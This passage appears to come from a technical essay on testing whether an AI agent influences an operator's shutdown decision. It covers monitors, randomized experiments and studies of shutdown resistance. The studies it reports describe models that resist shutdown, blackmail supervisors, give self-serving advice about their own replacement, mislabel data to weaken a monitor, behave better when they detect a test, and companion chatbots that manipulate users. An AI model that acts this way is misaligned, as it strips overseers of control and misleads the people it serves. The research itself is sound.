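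Suppose a different agent reports "alarm" during a fault on Monday, and the operator presses the button. On Tuesday it reports "calm" during the same kind of fault, and the operator does not press it. Two finite traces can refute a 2-safety requirement, but the formula compares them only if they start from the same conditions. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new execution, but nobody can reset a human operator. On Tuesday the operator remembers Monday's fault, which may have turned out to be trivial. Monday and Tuesday are therefore two parts of one trace, and one trace cannot violate the formula.

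If the operator can be reset, as a simulated one can, a single pair of runs can refute button noninterference. Matching pairs can confirm it only if the system is small enough for the tester to try every possible run, since otherwise the next pair may differ.

### Monitors that compare runs

A monitor that checks a hyperproperty while the system is running needs several traces to compare. Finkbeiner describes two ways to supply them. In *parallel monitoring*, the monitor follows a number of traces fixed in advance, all at once and state by state. For the button, this would mean running two sessions side by side with the same fault, one with the agent's reports and one with the reference program's. The two operators would have to be identical, including their memories. This is possible with simulated operators, but with two real people, a difference in temperament could be mistaken for the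 agent's influence.

In *sequential monitoring*, traces arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. The basic algorithm stores every trace and pairs each new one with all the earlier ones. It tracks each pair as the new trace grows and reports a violation as soon as a pair breaks the formula. After 1,000 sessions there are 499,500 pairs, so practical tools use compact storage and skip pairs they don't need to check.

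Sequential monitoring suits deployment logs, but the result depends on how much detail the logs contain. If they record only that a fault occurred, the monitor will compare a small leak with a fire and report the operator's different decisions as a violation. If they record the exact temperature, the time and the operator's full history, no two sessions will match, and the monitor will never report anything. An operator who acts partly at random causes more false reports. The monitor can also compare only sessions that took place, so it would never report a violation by Soother with a trusting operator.

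*Secure multi-execution*, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced in 2010, creates the missing runs by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The public copy receives a default value in place of every secret, and only this copy may produce public output, so the content of that output cannot depend on the secrets, however the program is written.

Applying this to the button directly would mean treating the operator as the program and the agent's report as the secret. A copy of the operator would receive no report, and only that copy could press the button. Even if one could copy the operator, this would defeat the purpose of having reports.

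Copying the agent is easier. Suppose Partisan, the program with a hidden goal setting, reads that setting from a file. A second copy could receive a file with the setting switched off, and only that copy's reports would go to the operator. Those reports would be the same whatever the real file contained. This method would not work if the programmer had built the setting into Partisan's code. It also would not change the reports from Soother, which sends "calm" whatever it stands to gain.

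### Experiments on an operator nobody can reset

Tschantz and colleagues developed a method for analysts who cannot read a system's code or reset it. They distinguish three ways of studying a system from outside. Monitoring means only watching the system, and testing means controlling it completely, including resetting it. In *experimenting*, which lies between the two, the analyst chooses some of the inputs and sees some of the outputs of a system that keeps running. A study of human operators is an experiment in this sense.

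Tschantz and colleagues prove that such an analyst can never be certain of interference, because a system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same outputs. For example, an operator who had decided in advance to press the button on Monday and not on Tuesday would behave just like one who followed the agent's reports. The analyst can never be certain of noninterference either, because the operator might respond to a report that nobody has tried.

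Interference is equivalent to a causal effect, by the theorem mentioned earlier, so the statistical methods that scientists use to detect causal effects also detect interference, with a known risk of error. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with a drug trial on mice. Each mouse either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody sees what would have happened to it otherwise. A mouse may be bound to live, bound to die, killed by the drug or saved by it. These possibilities correspond to the four rules for an operator during a fault: never press, always press, press only after "alarm", and press only after "calm". Suppose the scientist assigns the drug at random, and every treated mouse dies while every untreated one lives. With many mice, it is extremely unlikely that all those bound to die happened to get the drug.

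An experiment on the button could work as follows:

1. Prepare a number of sessions with the same simulated fault.
2. Assign each session at random to one of two groups, called arms. Operators in one arm receive the agent's reports, and those in the other receive the reference program's.
3. Treat both arms alike in every other way. For example, one arm should not have most of the night shifts.
4. Record whether the operator presses the button before a deadline.
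5. Calculate the difference in presses between the arms, and check how often chance alone would produce one as large.

Tschantz and colleagues recommend a *permutation test* for the last step. The analyst keeps the recorded decisions, reshuffles the sessions' arm labels, and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of all possible reshufflings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose each arm has three sessions, and the operator presses the button in all three with the reference program and in none with the agent. Six sessions can be divided into two arms of three in 20 ways, and only one of them gives a difference this large in this direction, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

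This test needs no model of how operators decide, and it works even if the sessions affect one another. Tschantz and colleagues found such effects in their study of Google's advertising, which used separate web browsers as experimental units. In one trial, browsers running alone received 37 different advertisements, while browsers running alongside seven others received 25. Operators who talk to each other between sessions could cause similar effects. The test still works because, if the reports affect no one, the labels are arbitrary and reshuffling them makes no meaningful difference.

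The method can provide strong evidence of influence. Tschantz and colleagues leave the detection of noninterference to future work.

### One hundred sessions per arm

Suppose there are 100 sessions in each arm, all with a fault. Operators press the button in 12 sessions with the agent's reports and in 30 with the reference program's, a difference of 18 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

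√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.056.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 7 to 29 points. The permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.0014, meaning that only about one reshuffling in 700 produces a difference this large in the same direction. The agent's reports almost certainly prevent some presses, but the number prevented could be as low as about 7 per 100 sessions or as high as about 29.

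Now suppose operators press in 20 sessions in each arm. The estimated difference is zero, but the interval extends about 11 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment would not rule out that the agent makes a press 11 points more or less likely. At the same press rates, narrowing the interval to one point in each direction would take about 12,300 sessions per arm.

An experiment can support a claim that influence is below some limit, but not that it is zero. The analyst should choose this limit, like the tolerance ε in Gerlach and colleagues' formula, before collecting data, and accept the agent only if the whole interval falls within it. Unlike the permutation test, the interval assumes that the sessions are independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger if the same five operators handle all 200 sessions. Equal totals can also hide opposite influences on different operators,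 so each operator needs enough sessions for a separate comparison.

### Experiments on stopping

Most published experiments on AI models and shutdown don't measure a person's decision. In one of the best-known experiments, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

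This score can be determined from a single transcript, so the experiment tests the stopping requirement, which is a trace property. The shutdown is automatic, so the model has no operator's decision to influence. The experiment does show that the wording of the instructions influences the model's behaviour. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

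In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied this effect in a similar environment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| to allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
| that allowing a shutdown took precedence over the task | 100% |
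| the same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| nothing in advance, but the request came after the task was finished | 100% |

They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless steps such as trying to submit answers early, so the model did not necessarily resist in the 93% of runs counted as failures. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not try to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs either. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models had been unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that this environment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

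A commenter on the post objected that a model might recognize that staying on helps with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Such a model could still resist in ways nobody thought to forbid. The results fit both explanations, since both predict that a model will comply once the instruction is explicit.

A measured compliance rate of 100% also has a margin of error. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with o4-mini, used only 100 runs per condition. The model resisted in 15% of runs under the original instructions (95% interval 8% to 22%) and in none under the clearer ones. The post reports a standard error of zero for the second result, but 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The clearer instructions reduced resistance,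 but 100 runs cannot show that they eliminated it.

### Influence on the person who decides

Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in which a model could threaten the supervisor who decides about a shutdown. A single transcript can show that the model made the threat, which is enough to violate Thornley's ban on *trying* to prevent a press. But the supervisor was fictional, so the experiment could not measure whether a threat changes anyone's decision. Lynch and colleagues also varied the scenario to find out what leads models to make threats. In one version, the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. According to a passage from their report quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail, so a conflict over goals was not necessary.

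An agent can also influence a shutdown decision by giving biased advice, which is difficult to recognize in a single answer. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested for this by comparing two runs. A model saw the test scores of a system in use and of a slightly better candidate, and was asked whether to switch, once in the role of each system. Advice against switching can be reasonable, because a small improvement may not be worth the trouble. But if the model advises against switching when it is the system in use and for switching when it is the candidate, its advice depends on its role and not only on the scores.

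Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the 23 models gave this pair of answers more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model answering at random would give this pair in 25% of scenarios, but it would give the opposite pair just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite pair to be extremely rare. The models may only have been playing the part they were given. The advice would be biased either way, but the experiment does not measure whether anyone would follow it.

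A newer experiment gave the models tools as well as questions. In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated person ask AI agents to carry out decisions about the agents themselves, such as accepting a shutdown or handing over their work. They counted self-preservation whenever an agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They found it in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

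Zhang and colleagues scored each episode separately, but they also compared scenarios that differed in one respect. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Another comparison, like the test that catches Partisan, kept the task the same but changed the agent's stake in it. Agents labelled examples of deception to train a monitoring system. They mislabelled deceptive examples in 21% of episodes when the system would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

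The experiment also shows that a log may reveal little about biased advice. Some agents had to evaluate themselves or recommend whether their organization should keep them. Of the cases in which they showed self-preservation, 65% involved covert behaviour, such as a slanted recommendation. Checks of the agents' recorded actions caught only about a quarter of the self-preservation cases, because an agent can submit a biased report using the same steps as an honest one. The simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision, so the results cover the agents' conduct but not its effect on an operator.

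Experiments on companion chatbots have measured an effect on people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells and found that 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as guilt or a hint of something left untold. To measure how such replies influence people, they ran experiments with 3,300 US adults and found that the replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment.

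This is close to Carey and Everitt's example of a chatbot that profits from long conversations. But leaving a chat is a much less serious decision than shutting down a faulty machine, so the effect on shutdown may differ in size. It may also differ in direction, since the same tactics made participants more inclined to give up the app. A test of influence on the shutdown button would need the same kind of experiment with trained operators, realistic faults and a working button.

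### When a model recognizes a test

Tschantz and colleagues warn that Google might treat visitors differently if it suspected them of probing its system. Any effect an experiment found would still be real, but it might not be typical. AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction.

A model may resist shutdown more in a test because it treats the shutdown as a puzzle. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, there were far fewer failures, but the share that included this possibility rose to 89%.

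A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Zhang and colleagues report a result from Lynch and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said the situation was an evaluation. The comparison was not randomized, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

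When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. They also examined the recorded reasoning of three models, two of which called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. They conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour. But telling a model about a test may change little if it already suspects one, and the experiment could not make the models believe that the situation was real.

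In the formula for button noninterference, being in a test counts as an outside condition. Tests compare test runs only with each other, so passing them establishes nothing about ordinary use if the model can tell the difference. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and reports faults in those, but otherwise always sends "calm". If the operator trusts these messages, a fault leads to a press in 90% of tests. If a reference program that always reports faults leads to a press every time, the tests put the model's influence at 10 percentage points. In ordinary use, which the model never classifies as a test, it always sends "calm", so its influence is 100 percentage points.

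More realistic tests would reduce this problem, but they are hard to build. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and concludes that none provided strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. It adds that responsible researchers may never be able to run a sufficiently realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour.

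For less dangerous systems, an operator could run the experiment during ordinary use. After the agent writes its report, a random draw would decide whether the person at the button receives that report or a standard request to inspect the machine. Because the draw comes later, the agent could not adapt its report to the result. But if faults occur in 1% of sessions, it would take about 20,000 sessions to collect 100 faults in each arm, and someone would have to identify afterwards the sessions whose faults went unnoticed.
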